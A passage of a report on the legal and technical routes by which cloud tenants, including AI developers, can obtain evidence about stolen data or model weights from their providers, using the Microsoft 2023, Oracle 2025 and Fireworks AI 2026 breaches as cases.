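Not every bank has such terms yet. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, said in a March 2026 interview that some were behind in renegotiating contracts with their providers. Liber (2026) adds in *Securing NIS2, DORA compliance in the cloud supply chain* that customers of cloud software often can't see much of their provider's security controls or of the other companies it depends on.

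### Whether banks investigate incidents this way

There seems to be no public account of a bank using its rights under DORA to find out who got into a particular machine. Financial companies in the EU reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. About 29% of them, or roughly 980, came from failures at outside providers, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. In any of these, a company might have wanted to investigate its supplier.

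Most of these were probably outages, after which a bank mainly wants the service back. Only about 10% of all the incidents were cybersecurity incidents. Banks also have little reason to publicise a break-in or the audit that followed, so some may have used their rights quietly. At a March 2026 seminar summarised in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), an industry speaker said that the Act's decisive test would come with a major incident.

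The ECB's inspections on this subject are of banks rather than their providers. According to Libnanews' *Banks*, the ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026) include more inspections of how banks manage their providers and a review of banks' dependence on cloud services. The review covers whether a bank could keep working if a provider failed, so a bank could pass it without ever having seen a host log.

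### Direct oversight of the largest providers

DORA also lets public authorities directly examine providers designated as critical to the financial sector. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, decide which providers to designate. The ESAs' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) contains 19 companies, including the European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. It also includes Equinix and InterXion, which run buildings where other companies install their servers. It doesn't include CoreWeave, Nebius or any company known mainly for AI models. PwC Legal (2026) reports that the banking authority leads the oversight of all 19.

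The lead overseer has most of the powers a suspicious tenant would want. It can examine and copy records, summon the provider's representatives to explain them, and request records of data traffic. Its inspectors can enter a data centre and seal rooms or records while they work. They normally give notice, but may arrive without it in an emergency or if notice would make the inspection ineffective.

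A provider that refuses can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a provider with €100 billion in yearly revenue, that is about €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months. The penalty can't begin until at least 30 days after the provider receives notice of what it must do. Google keeps its camera footage for at most 30 days, so footage recorded before the notice could be gone by then.

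These powers are weaker outside the EU, where a lot of AI hardware is located. The overseer can inspect a site there only if the provider consents and the country's own authority does not object. Even then, it can't summon representatives, request traffic records or seal anything. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

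The UK has an agreement with the EU about such visits. According to Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight*, the ESAs typically give three to six weeks' notice of an inspection in Britain. The agreement isn't binding, and the provider can still refuse an inspection.

A bank can't order an inspection, and it has no right to the evidence that inspectors collect. The overseer assesses how well the provider manages risk and makes recommendations within three months of an inspection. The ECB says it will tell banks about risks identified in the recommendations. A bank might learn that a provider has been careless with staff access to hosts, but it wouldn't learn who logged in to the host running its workloads.

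The authorities have only recently begun overseeing critical providers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) described examinations as still to come, and the ESAs (2025) planned the first complete cycle for 2026. The ECB said in March that the oversight system had been fully operational since January. At the Eurofi seminar the same month, a speaker from a large cloud provider said the system was "at an early stage" and described the first contacts as constructive. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of any published inspection results, including any about a break-in.

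US bank regulators have a similar power under the Bank Service Company Act, which lets them examine companies that perform certain services for banks. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon site in Virginia, where an employee accompanied them and they could read documents on Amazon's laptops but take nothing away. A right to take copies, like the one in DORA, would have helped them.

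### AI developers have no such right

No law in the EU, the UK or the US appears to give AI developers a comparable right over the companies that host their models. DORA protects only financial companies, as does the UK's system for critical third parties, under which the Treasury designates providers and financial regulators oversee them. European data protection law can help AI developers, but only when personal data is involved.

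A legal right of access would help developers meet some of their duties under EU law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. If the evidence is on a rented host, the developer has to write that report from whatever the provider chooses to share.

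European financial law treats AI developers as suppliers whom banks may audit. On 31 July 2026 the European Supervisory Authorities issued a statement on how financial companies should manage the risks of the most advanced AI models. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, the statement puts no new legal duties on the developers, but they should expect more detailed questions from customers about security and subcontractors.

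If a bank uses a developer's model for a critical function and the developer runs it on rented GPUs, the bank will want its inspection right to extend to the GPU provider. Under the Commission's rules, a bank's policy on such contracts should also cover subcontractors. The bank might then have a right to inspect a host that the developer can't. A developer with bank customers could use this in negotiations with the provider, which may have to accept inspections anyway to keep that business.

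### What a tenant can get from a US court

A tenant without an audit right can try to get the evidence through a court. In the United States this usually means discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other and from outsiders. Each step has its own legal threshold, and the later steps take longer than logs are kept.

| Step | What the tenant must show | Time |
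|---|---|---|
| Letter demanding preservation | Nothing, but it may not bind a provider that is only a witness | A day |
| Petition to secure evidence before suing | That it expects to sue but can't yet, and that particular evidence may be lost | Normally 21 days' notice before the hearing |
| Early subpoena in a suit against an unknown thief | A plausible claim, and that it needs the records to identify the thief | Often weeks |
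| Ordinary discovery in a suit against the provider | A plausible claim against the provider | Up to about 100 days from serving the complaint, if nobody delays |

The 100 days come from the federal rules. A judge should normally set a timetable within 90 days after the complaint is served, and the two sides must meet at least 21 days before that. After they meet, the provider has 30 days to answer a request for documents. By then, Amazon's default 90-day history no longer includes anything from before the suit, unless somebody saved it.

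Preservation therefore comes first. A lawyer's letter requesting it costs little, and a court penalty cannot restore deleted logs. Courts do punish companies that let evidence disappear. In *Epic Games v. Google*, Google had left its employees to decide whether to keep chats that its software otherwise deleted after 24 hours. In 2023 the judge told the jury that it could infer the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. Under US federal rules, a court may give that instruction only if it finds that the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. Carelessness leads to milder measures.

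A letter is much weaker when the provider is only a witness to someone else's theft, because witnesses generally have no duty to keep records for another company's lawsuit until they receive a subpoena. A tenant that writes "we don't suspect you" may therefore give up some protection, and it should probably say it is still considering claims against the provider.

Courts can also order a company to stop deleting logs. In May 2025, the judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, and the duty lasted until September. OpenAI objected that this harmed its users' privacy. A cloud provider would make the same argument about its other customers, so a tenant should ask for an order that covers only one host and a few days of records.

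The petition before suing is a good fit for a suspect server. In *Deiulemar v. M/V Allegra* (1999), a company that had chartered a ship wanted to inspect it in Baltimore before repairs changed its condition and it left the country. An appeals court upheld the inspection. A tenant could make a similar argument about a server that the provider is about to wipe or return to its manufacturer. But courts don't let people use these petitions to find out whether they have a case, so the tenant must already know roughly what the evidence will be.

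If the thief is unknown, the tenant can sue "John Doe" and ask to subpoena the provider at once. In *Columbia Insurance v. Seescandy.com* (1999), a federal court in California asked such plaintiffs to show that a real person was responsible, that they had tried to identify that person, and that their claim could survive a motion to dismiss. *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010) helps a tenant with little evidence, because it allows a complaint to rest partly on belief when the facts are in the defendant's hands. The complaint still needs some facts. An unexplained terabyte of outgoing traffic might be enough, but a restart almost certainly wouldn't be.

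The Stored Communications Act limits what the tenant can get. If the thief copied the weights to another account at the same provider, a civil subpoena can obtain the account holder's name and connection records. It generally can't obtain the account's contents, as a federal court held in 2008 when it blocked a subpoena to AOL for a customer's emails. The tenant could therefore learn who rented the destination machine but still be unable to check whether the stolen weights are on it.

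Judges are also cautious about ordering forensic copies of a company's computers. In *John B. v. Goetz* (2008), an appeals court set aside an order for such copies and wrote that doubts about the other side's honesty don't justify them on their own. In *Ameriwood v. Liberman* (2006), the court allowed copying because former employees had allegedly used those computers to take trade secrets. It had an independent expert copy the disks and give the recovered files first to the defendants' lawyer, who could hold back private material. The same procedure would suit a host that holds several customers' data.

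### A trade secret claim over weights

The owner would usually sue a thief under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It has to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, that the information has economic value because it is secret, and that the defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used it. Unreleased weights should meet the first two conditions if the owner restricted access to them. They are also easier to identify than most secrets, since the owner can specify them exactly with a file's hash.

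The third condition is the hardest to meet, and the proof may be on the provider's machines. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secret complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to file a new one. xAI had described what its former employees took but had not alleged enough about what OpenAI itself had done. A tenant would face the same problem if it found that a rival had a suspiciously similar model, or if it knew its weights had been copied but couldn't link anyone to the copying.

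The Act is of limited use against the provider. Poor security isn't misappropriation, and a technician who steals weights to sell them is unlikely to count as acting for the company. Claims against the provider will mostly be for breach of contract, subject to the contract's limits on damages. The Act lets courts seize property without warning in extraordinary cases, but only from someone who took the secret improperly or conspired to do so, which rules out an innocent provider's servers. An owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have, but few logs are kept that long.

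### What the police can compel

Police and prosecutors can immediately require a provider to preserve records, which a tenant can't do. Under the Stored Communications Act, a provider that receives a preservation request from a government agency must keep the records it already has for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. The agency doesn't need a judge's approval and doesn't have to show any evidence first. The provider doesn't have to start new logs, so the request only helps if the agency sends it before the existing ones expire.

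With a warrant, investigators can obtain the contents of a suspect's cloud account, which are not available through a civil subpoena. They need probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime, but they don't need to suspect the provider. The Supreme Court held in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) that police may search the premises of someone who isn't suspected of a crime. The FBI used warrants to search the home and cloud accounts of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied secrets about the company's AI chips and software. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

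The 2019 theft from the bank Capital One is closer to the situation of a tenant on rented machines. Paige Thompson, who had left Amazon Web Services almost three years earlier, got into the bank's storage on Amazon through a badly configured firewall and copied data about more than 100 million people. She copied the data on 22 and 23 March. A stranger tipped off the bank 117 days later, on 17 July, when Amazon's default history would no longer have covered those days. Capital One had kept its own logs, which showed the intruder's commands. The FBI searched Thompson's home and arrested her on 29 July.

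Neither Capital One nor the FBI needed access to a host to identify the intruder, because she had entered through the bank's own systems and boasted about it online. If she had copied the data from the hypervisor, agents would have needed Amazon's records.

A tenant can report a crime but can't make the police investigate, and if they do, it loses control of the evidence. Prosecutors may ask a court to forbid the provider from telling anyone about a warrant. Grand jury secrecy rules also restrict what prosecutors can share with the tenant, who may have to wait for the indictment to find out how the intruder got in.

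## Breaches inside the provider: Microsoft in 2023 and Oracle in 2025

Unlike the Capital One thief, the intruders at Microsoft in 2023 and Oracle in 2025 got into login systems that only the provider could examine. These systems control who can access each customer's account, so someone who steals data from them may be able to return later posing as a legitimate user.

### How the State Department noticed

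In May and June 2023, a hacking group read mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for companies and governments. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and believes that it spies for China. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the US government had set up to investigate major incidents.

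When a user logs in, Microsoft's login service issues a token, a piece of data that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. The email service checks the signature before it opens the mailbox. Storm-0558 had a copy of a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, so it could create valid tokens in other people's names. The key should not have worked for business and government accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made Exchange Online accept it for those accounts too. As a result, the group could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox.

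The intruders didn't need a password or an infected laptop, so the usual signs of a break-in were missing. The State Department detected them through MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access. Its security team had used the log to list every application that read the department's mail, and had written rules to flag departures from the normal pattern. On 16 June 2023 one of these rules, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been innocent, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Within three days it had identified six compromised accounts, some belonging to staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing, and it later found seven more.

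An AI company could monitor access to its weights in the same way. This should work better than it does for a large organisation's mailboxes, which have many legitimate readers, because only a few programs should ever read a weights file and an unfamiliar one would stand out. The company would need a log of file reads, which Amazon and Google leave off by default.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tested whether the intruders could have avoided the MailItemsAccessed log. CISA couldn't forge a token without the stolen key, but it generated similar tokens legitimately and used them to copy mail as the group had done. It concluded that anyone copying mail this way would leave entries in the log. The test covered only copying through the email service's normal interface, not from Microsoft's disks.

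### Customers who hadn't paid for the log

Microsoft included MailItemsAccessed only in its premium audit product, which the State Department had bought as part of an expensive government licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had it. Microsoft eventually counted 22 affected organisations, including the State Department, and 503 related personal accounts. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

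The Commerce Department didn't have the premium log and learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft first dated the theft of data to 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed access from 6 June. Microsoft switched on the premium log for victims who lacked it, but couldn't supply earlier entries because it had never collected them for customers without the licence.

Microsoft also had logs that its own teams use to watch attackers, and it told the Commerce Department that some of its findings came from them. The department asked for these logs to make its own assessment. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft shared parts of the department's audit logs and a list of network addresses to search for, which wasn't enough for a complete assessment. The department therefore had to rely partly on Microsoft's account of what the intruders had done.

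Without the premium log, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also couldn't verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. It spent its first two days collecting victims' phones and other devices on Microsoft's initial advice, because Microsoft wrongly suspected that the intruders were stealing tokens from those devices.

Some of the best evidence came from a rented virtual server that Storm-0558 had used at an American hosting company. On 21 June, the US government obtained an image of the server's disk through a legal order. The image gave investigators useful information about how the group worked, and analysis of a seized server revealed one more compromised State Department account. Microsoft's private customers couldn't have obtained such an image so quickly, because they would have needed the police or a court.

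Detailed logs are valuable after a warning even if nobody reads them day to day, because investigators can go back through them. The Commerce Department had no such logs to search when it received its warning. There is a case for charging for detailed logs, because they take up a lot of storage and the Board heard that few organisations analysed MailItemsAccessed closely even when they had it. Smaller organisations would struggle to do what the State Department did.

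Some victims also mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon received an email prompting him to change his password and thought it might be fraudulent, so he changed the password without using the link. The FBI told him about the intrusion a month later.

### The stolen key

Microsoft took ten days to identify the type of intrusion. It first assumed that someone had stolen passwords or compromised devices. On 26 June it discovered that the intruders' tokens were signed with its own 2016 key.

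The discovery made it much easier to find the victims. Microsoft's login service no longer signed anything with that key, so every new token signed with it had to be a forgery, and Microsoft could search its logs for them. No customer could have done this search. Microsoft's search was also limited, because it normally kept such logs for 30 days, and the Board heard that the intrusion might have begun before the published start date of 15 May.

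Microsoft has never established how the group got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an employee and a quantum computer capable of breaking the encryption, and assigned teams to investigate them. In September 2023 it published what it called the most probable explanation:

1. In April 2021 a program in the signing system crashed, and the system saved a copy of the program's memory, known as a crash dump, that accidentally contained the key.
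2. Staff moved the dump from the isolated signing system to the ordinary corporate network so that engineers could study the crash.
3. Storm-0558, which had taken over an engineer's account in 2021, found the dump there.

Microsoft acknowledged that it had no log of the theft itself. Soon after publishing this explanation, it realised that it had no evidence for the first step either, because it had never found a dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November 2023 but corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. The correction kept a broader form of the theory, in which the key left the signing system because of a mistake and the group reached it through the engineer's account.

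The theft could therefore have happened at any time between the key's creation in 2016 and its first known use in 2023. The Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys. Microsoft's internal investigation found no evidence of a malicious employee, but customers could not check this. They also could not tell whether Microsoft had closed the route the thief used, since nobody knew what it was.

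Better records would have helped. The Board recommended that providers log all access to such keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key is retired. Under that rule, Microsoft would still have had records going back to 2016. Google goes further where it can by recording each login token when it issues one. A forged token then has no matching entry, so a provider could detect it without waiting for a customer to complain.

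### Free logs and the end of the Board

Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would add detailed records of email access, and more than 30 other types of log data, to its standard audit product at no extra cost. It also extended the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. US federal agencies got the additional logs in early 2024, and other customers got them later. The standard product now records when someone opens or sends mail and what they search for in mailboxes and shared documents. Customers still pay more to keep most of these records for a year or longer.

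A customer in the Commerce Department's position could now look back through about six months of logs. But these free logs cover Microsoft's office software. A tenant that keeps model weights in Azure, Microsoft's cloud for renting machines and storage, has to switch on a separate log of file reads and pay to store it. The free logs also don't cover what happens inside Microsoft's own signing systems.

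The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted a stricter rule for the whole industry. Every access to a customer's business data, including access by the provider, would create a log entry that the customer could read without extra charge for at least six months. Amazon's and Google's default settings don't meet this standard. If providers did meet it, a tenant that suspected a technician could start by checking the logs.

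The Board couldn't compel anyone to answer its questions, but Microsoft cooperated, and the review made public things that Microsoft had not volunteered. The Trump administration dismissed the Board's members in January 2025. They were then investigating Salt Typhoon, an intrusion into American phone and broadband networks that officials attribute to China (Puri, 2026, *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board*). No body with the same task seems to have replaced the Board. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies like OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The proposed board's scope might not cover a person who steals model weights with an ordinary stolen key.

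### Six million records for sale

On 20 March 2025, two months after the dismissals, someone using the name rose87168 advertised about six million records on a cybercrime forum and claimed to have taken them from Oracle Cloud's customer login servers. According to a *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, the offer included encrypted passwords, password hashes, key files and a list of 140,000 domain names belonging to supposed victims. Companies could pay to have their data removed. The seller admitted being unable to crack the passwords and asked other criminals for help.

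In reply, an Oracle spokesperson told SecurityWeek that "there has been no breach of Oracle Cloud" and that no Oracle Cloud customer had lost any data.

The seller then tried to prove the claim by pointing to an archived copy of a web page on login.us2.oraclecloud.com, one of Oracle's login servers. The security researcher Beaumont (2025) argued in *Oracle attempt to hide serious cybersecurity incident from customers in Oracle SaaS* that the page strongly suggested the seller could write files to a server that only Oracle manages. Somebody later had the archived copy removed. The seller also released a several-hour recording of what appeared to be an internal Oracle meeting.

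Being able to write a file to a server doesn't prove that someone copied its database, so researchers also checked the records. The security company CloudSEK compared the list of domains with public code and guides written by Oracle's partners, according to ITPro's *Oracle breach claims spark war of words with security researchers*. Many matched real Oracle customers. This is fairly weak evidence, because a forger could have compiled the list from the same public sources. Trustwave, another security company, found that the sample looked like data from Oracle's login systems (SiliconANGLE, 2025), but a forger who knew those systems could have imitated the format.

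Only customers could do a stronger check. Several companies anonymously told the news site BleepingComputer that the names and email addresses in the sample were genuine, according to ChannelE2E's *Customers Validate Exposed Oracle Data Amid Breach Denial*. Alon Gal of the security company Hudson Rock got 10,000 records from the seller and asked those of his own customers who appeared in them four questions:

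- Do these user accounts exist?
- Do the tenant IDs match yours?
- Are these live systems or test systems?
- Can these accounts reach sensitive data?

Techzine's *Oracle hack* reported that three customers had confirmed the data was authentic. One said that the users were real and that some of the accounts had access to sensitive information. Three is a tiny fraction of the 140,000 supposed victims, and the seller had chosen the sample. But details like tenant IDs are hard to guess, and together with the uploaded file they made it very unlikely that the breach was invented.

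### What each kind of customer could find out

Oracle's customers could now show that the stolen records described their accounts, but they still couldn't tell which Oracle system the records came from, because an older login system and its replacement may hold the same names and addresses. The customers' own machines probably had no trace of the theft, since the intruder didn't need to access them.

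| Question | State Department | Commerce Department | Oracle customer in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did someone get our data? | Yes, from its own alerts | Yes, but only because Microsoft told it | Yes, by comparing the sample with its own accounts |
| When? | Its log recorded each access | Microsoft gave a date and later corrected it | At best, a rough guess from the newest record |
| Which of the provider's systems failed? | Microsoft found that someone had forged its login tokens | Same answer from Microsoft | Oracle named no specific service |
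| How did the intruder get into it? | Microsoft doesn't know how the key got out | Same | Oracle gave no public explanation |

The State Department did better because the intruders had to use the email service to get what they wanted, and the department had a log of that service. At Oracle, the thief, rose87168, stole login records from servers whose logs Oracle held. Customers could learn about the theft only because rose87168 tried to sell the data. Otherwise, most would probably have had no reason to look.

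An AI company whose weights turned up for sale would be in the same position. It could confirm within minutes by comparing file hashes that the weights were its own, but it couldn't tell from the match whether they came from the storage service, a GPU server or an employee's laptop.

### "Two obsolete servers"

In early April, Oracle began privately telling some clients that a hacker had broken into a computer system and stolen old login credentials. Reuters' *Oracle tells clients of second recent hack, log-in data stolen*, relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that Oracle said the FBI and the security company CrowdStrike were investigating. Customers told Beaumont that these notices were only verbal, according to SecurityWeek. That left them with nothing in writing to show their regulators or lawyers.

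Oracle then sent customers written notices on 7 April. SecurityWeek's *Oracle Faces Mounting Criticism as It Notifies Customers of Hack* quotes one, in which Oracle confirmed that a hacker had taken user names from "two obsolete servers that were never part of OCI" (Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, the company's current cloud). Oracle added that the passwords on the servers were encrypted or hashed, so the hacker couldn't have used them to get into customers' systems.

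Oracle's two statements are consistent if "Oracle Cloud" means only OCI. Beaumont believed the servers belonged to Oracle Classic, the new name for the company's older cloud services, and accused Oracle of wordplay. Oracle didn't clarify whether he was right, according to Techzine's *Oracle confirms data breach via outdated servers, denies breach of cloud*. A customer who read in March that no Oracle Cloud customer had lost any data would have been unlikely to realize that the statement excluded an older Oracle cloud.

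Customers could check the age of the data themselves. Oracle told clients that the system was last used in 2017, but the seller reportedly produced records from late 2024 and from 2025, according to Tech Monitor. If a customer found in the sample an employee it had hired in 2024, then either the old system was still receiving data seven years after its supposed last use, or the hacker had also reached a newer one. The customer couldn't tell which, but it could ask Oracle to answer that specific question in writing.

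Oracle had some reason to be cautious, since criminals often exaggerate, early findings are often wrong, and the FBI may prefer a company to say little during an investigation. Oracle was also apparently right that nobody had cracked the passwords. But these were reasons to say "we are investigating", and Oracle instead issued a flat denial without technical evidence. A year earlier, the Cyber Safety Review Board had recommended that providers tell customers at the start of an investigation what they know and what they don't.

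The denial looks worse if Oracle already knew about the intrusion. The security company CybelAngel, citing an unnamed source, reported that an intruder had been in Oracle's shared login service since as early as January 2025 and that Oracle had noticed in late February. The intruder had supposedly got in through a Java weakness from 2020 and installed malware that copied the login database. CloudSEK suspected a different known weakness, in Oracle's login software. Oracle hasn't publicly confirmed how the intruder got in.

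Customers had little formal basis for pressing Oracle. Oracle's *Information Security Incident Response* policy defines a security incident as an event that Oracle itself "has determined" to involve an actual or potential loss of security in the assets it manages. Some customers may have stronger terms in their individual contracts.

### Advice without an explanation

American authorities couldn't tell customers what had happened either. FINRA emailed the firms whose domains appeared on the seller's list but said it could not confirm whether Oracle's services were affected. On 16 April, nine days after Oracle's written notices, CISA (2025) still called the compromise "potential" and its scope and impact unconfirmed.

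CISA advised customers not to wait for an answer before resetting passwords that might have been stolen, checking logs for unusual logins, and requiring a second proof of identity that a fake login page can't capture, especially for administrators. It worried most about passwords and keys written directly into scripts and software templates, because these are easy to overlook and may keep working for years.

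This was sensible advice, because replacing a password works regardless of which server it leaked from. It is less helpful for finding out whether a thief had already used the password. If CybelAngel's source was right, the intruder might have been inside Oracle's login service in early January. By the time CISA's alert came out, Amazon's default history, for example, no longer went back that far.

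### What has come out since

No lawsuit appears to have produced further evidence about the login theft. Much more has emerged about a separate breach at Oracle Health, the medical records company formerly called Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. In January 2025 an intruder used stolen credentials to get into old Cerner servers that Oracle hadn't yet moved to its own cloud, and copied patients' records.

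The hospitals were in much the same position as tenants, because the evidence was on Oracle's servers. Baylor Scott & White says that Oracle Health told it about the breach in April 2025 and supplied a list of affected patients on 6 October. Two other hospitals received their lists only in November, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Almost 20 Million Individuals Affected by 2025 Data Breach at Oracle Health/Cerner* (2026). Oracle Health nevertheless told hospitals that it was up to them to decide whether the law required them to report the breach. Baylor also says that law enforcement had asked for patient notices to be held back, so some of the delay may have had nothing to do with Oracle.

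After patients sued, Oracle Health's lawyers told a patient's lawyer that the breach might have affected 80 hospitals, a figure the company hadn't published. More came out through state notification laws. In August 2025 the known total, added up from reports to a few states, was 14,485 people. In October 2026 information from the Texas attorney general put it at almost 20 million. *Texas AG Says Oracle Health’s 2025 Breach Affected 20M Individuals* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that major questions remain about who the intruder was and how they got access.

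These disclosures happened mostly because American law requires companies to report stolen medical and personal data. A leak of an AI company's weights from an old server would trigger few of the same reports, and there would be no patients to sue over it.

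## The attacks on AI hosting platforms in autumn 2026

Oracle's customers had one company to question about a breach, but customers of an AI hosting platform may have two or more, because the platform often rents its machines from another company. In October 2026, intruders broke into one such platform, Fireworks AI, twice in less than three weeks and reached some of its customers' model weights.

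Fireworks lets developers run and train open models, whose weights anyone can download. It has more than 10,000 customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story. Sacra's investor research, *Fireworks Cloud GPU Dependency*, explains that Fireworks doesn't own the GPUs it sells time on and has to get them from cloud companies.

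### The two intrusions

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew that day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks notices someone misusing its internal credentials | Fireworks |
| 7 October | An intruder copies records of Uber's drivers | Perhaps nobody |
| 9 October | Fireworks tells Uber and publishes a bulletin | Uber; the public, in outline |
| 13 October | Uber establishes that the intruder reached drivers' personal data | Uber |
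| 23 October | Someone breaks into a cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' development machines | Unclear |
| 24 October | The intruder moves on to those machines and reaches more customer data | Fireworks |
| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace offers a tampered extension for 11 hours | Cursor |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion about the intrusion | Notion |
| 9 November | Fireworks announces that the intruders reached datasets and model weights | The public |
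| 13 November | Cursor traces its own breach to a key it had given Fireworks | The public |

The first intrusion looked minor in Fireworks' bulletin of 9 October. According to the summary in Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), a third party had used internal credentials to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and developers often keep passwords and access keys in them. Fireworks said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, personal information or model requests.

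Fireworks corrected its bulletin in November. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes the update, in which Fireworks explained that it knew only about the stored secrets when it published the bulletin. It had since found that the intruder also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete models.

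The bulletin was probably an honest account of what Fireworks had found after three days. Fireworks claimed only that it had "no evidence" of access, which is weaker than claiming there had been no access. But a customer with weights on the platform would have taken the bulletin as reassurance and stopped looking. By 13 October Uber knew that the intruder had reached personal data, so for almost four weeks at least one customer had more accurate information than the public bulletin gave. Fireworks may have told other affected customers privately before it corrected the bulletin.

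"Incomplete models" could mean copies saved in the middle of training, or only some of the files that make up a model. UNN's version of the Bloomberg story refers to partially created models, which suggests the first meaning. A thief can run a copy saved during training, though it may perform worse than the finished model. If some of the files are missing, the thief might be unable to run the model. The owner would need a list of the copied files and their sizes to know which kind was taken, and the files were on Fireworks' systems.

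Traffic records might not help much either. Many companies that use hosting platforms adjust an open model instead of training their own, and they often save only the adjustments. These might fill 200 megabytes, which takes 16 seconds to copy at 100 megabits a second. A theft that small is less likely to show up in a traffic graph or on a bill than the theft of a terabyte.

The second intrusion began on 23 October with a security incident at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines, according to Inc. Russia's summary of Fireworks' statement of 9 November. The next day the intruder used that access to get into the development machines and run unauthorised programs, and Fireworks noticed the same day. Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by UNN, said the intruder reached tens of thousands of files. They dated the break-in at the provider to 24 October, not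 the 23rd.

Fireworks could examine its own machines, where the unauthorised programs should have left traces, but evidence of how the intruder reached those machines from the provider's systems would be in the provider's records. The route affects how completely Fireworks could list the stolen files on its own. If the intruder only logged in and copied files, Fireworks could probably reconstruct most of the theft from its own logs. If the intruder could also give commands through the provider's control plane, they might have taken snapshots of whole disks without touching the running machines, and Fireworks' logs would miss that part of the theft. Fireworks blamed the unauthorised programs for the additional loss of data, which suggests the first possibility, but it would need the provider's records to rule out the second.

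### Uber's storage

Uber had set up a dedicated cloud storage area for Fireworks' work. Uber's lawyer wrote in a filing with Iowa's attorney general, quoted in ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*, that the company's cloud security team oversaw this area and had switched on alerts. No alert went off, because the intruder had valid credentials and used data flows that the compromise of Fireworks had opened.

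The State Department caught its intruders in 2023 because an unfamiliar application was reading its mail. But Fireworks was supposed to read Uber's storage, so an intruder with its credentials would have looked much like Fireworks doing its job. An alert based on volume might have caught an intruder who read far more than a normal job would, but not one who copied the same files that Fireworks usually read.

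Fireworks told Uber about the breach on 9 October, and Uber immediately cut its data connections, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* (2026). Uber's investigation found that the data was stolen on 7 October, one day after Fireworks first noticed the malicious activity, so a warning on the 6th might have prevented the theft. Fireworks may not have known that early which customers' data the stolen credentials gave access to. It notified affected customers between 7 and 9 October, which is fast by the standards of Microsoft or Oracle but was too late to prevent the theft of Uber's data.

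Reports differ on where the data was. Gil, in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*, reports from Uber's California notice that the intruder used the credentials to access Uber's account with the provider. The Iowa filing describes storage that Uber managed. Both can be true if the Fireworks account contained a way into Uber's storage. The difference matters for an investigation because Uber could search its own storage logs but would have to ask Fireworks for the logs of an account there. Uber established in only four days that the intruder had reached drivers' data, which suggests that it had usable records of its own or got good ones from Fireworks.

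Outsiders had trouble getting basic facts. Engadget's *Uber drivers' information stolen in a third-party hack* gives 9 October as the date of the hack, but that was the day Uber heard about it. *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach* reports that Uber referred Whittaker's questions to Fireworks, whose spokesperson confirmed the incident but didn't answer them. The early state filings added up to 7,870 drivers in three states. ITPro later counted at least 16,236, and Inc. Russia reports that Uber is notifying almost 150,000.

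### Cursor's key

Cursor, a coding tool owned by SpaceX, also shared data with Fireworks through its own storage. It had given Fireworks a key to a read-only storage container, and the intruder obtained that key and copied the contents, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026). The container held records of users' sessions with coding agents, mostly from 2025, and some still included passwords and keys.

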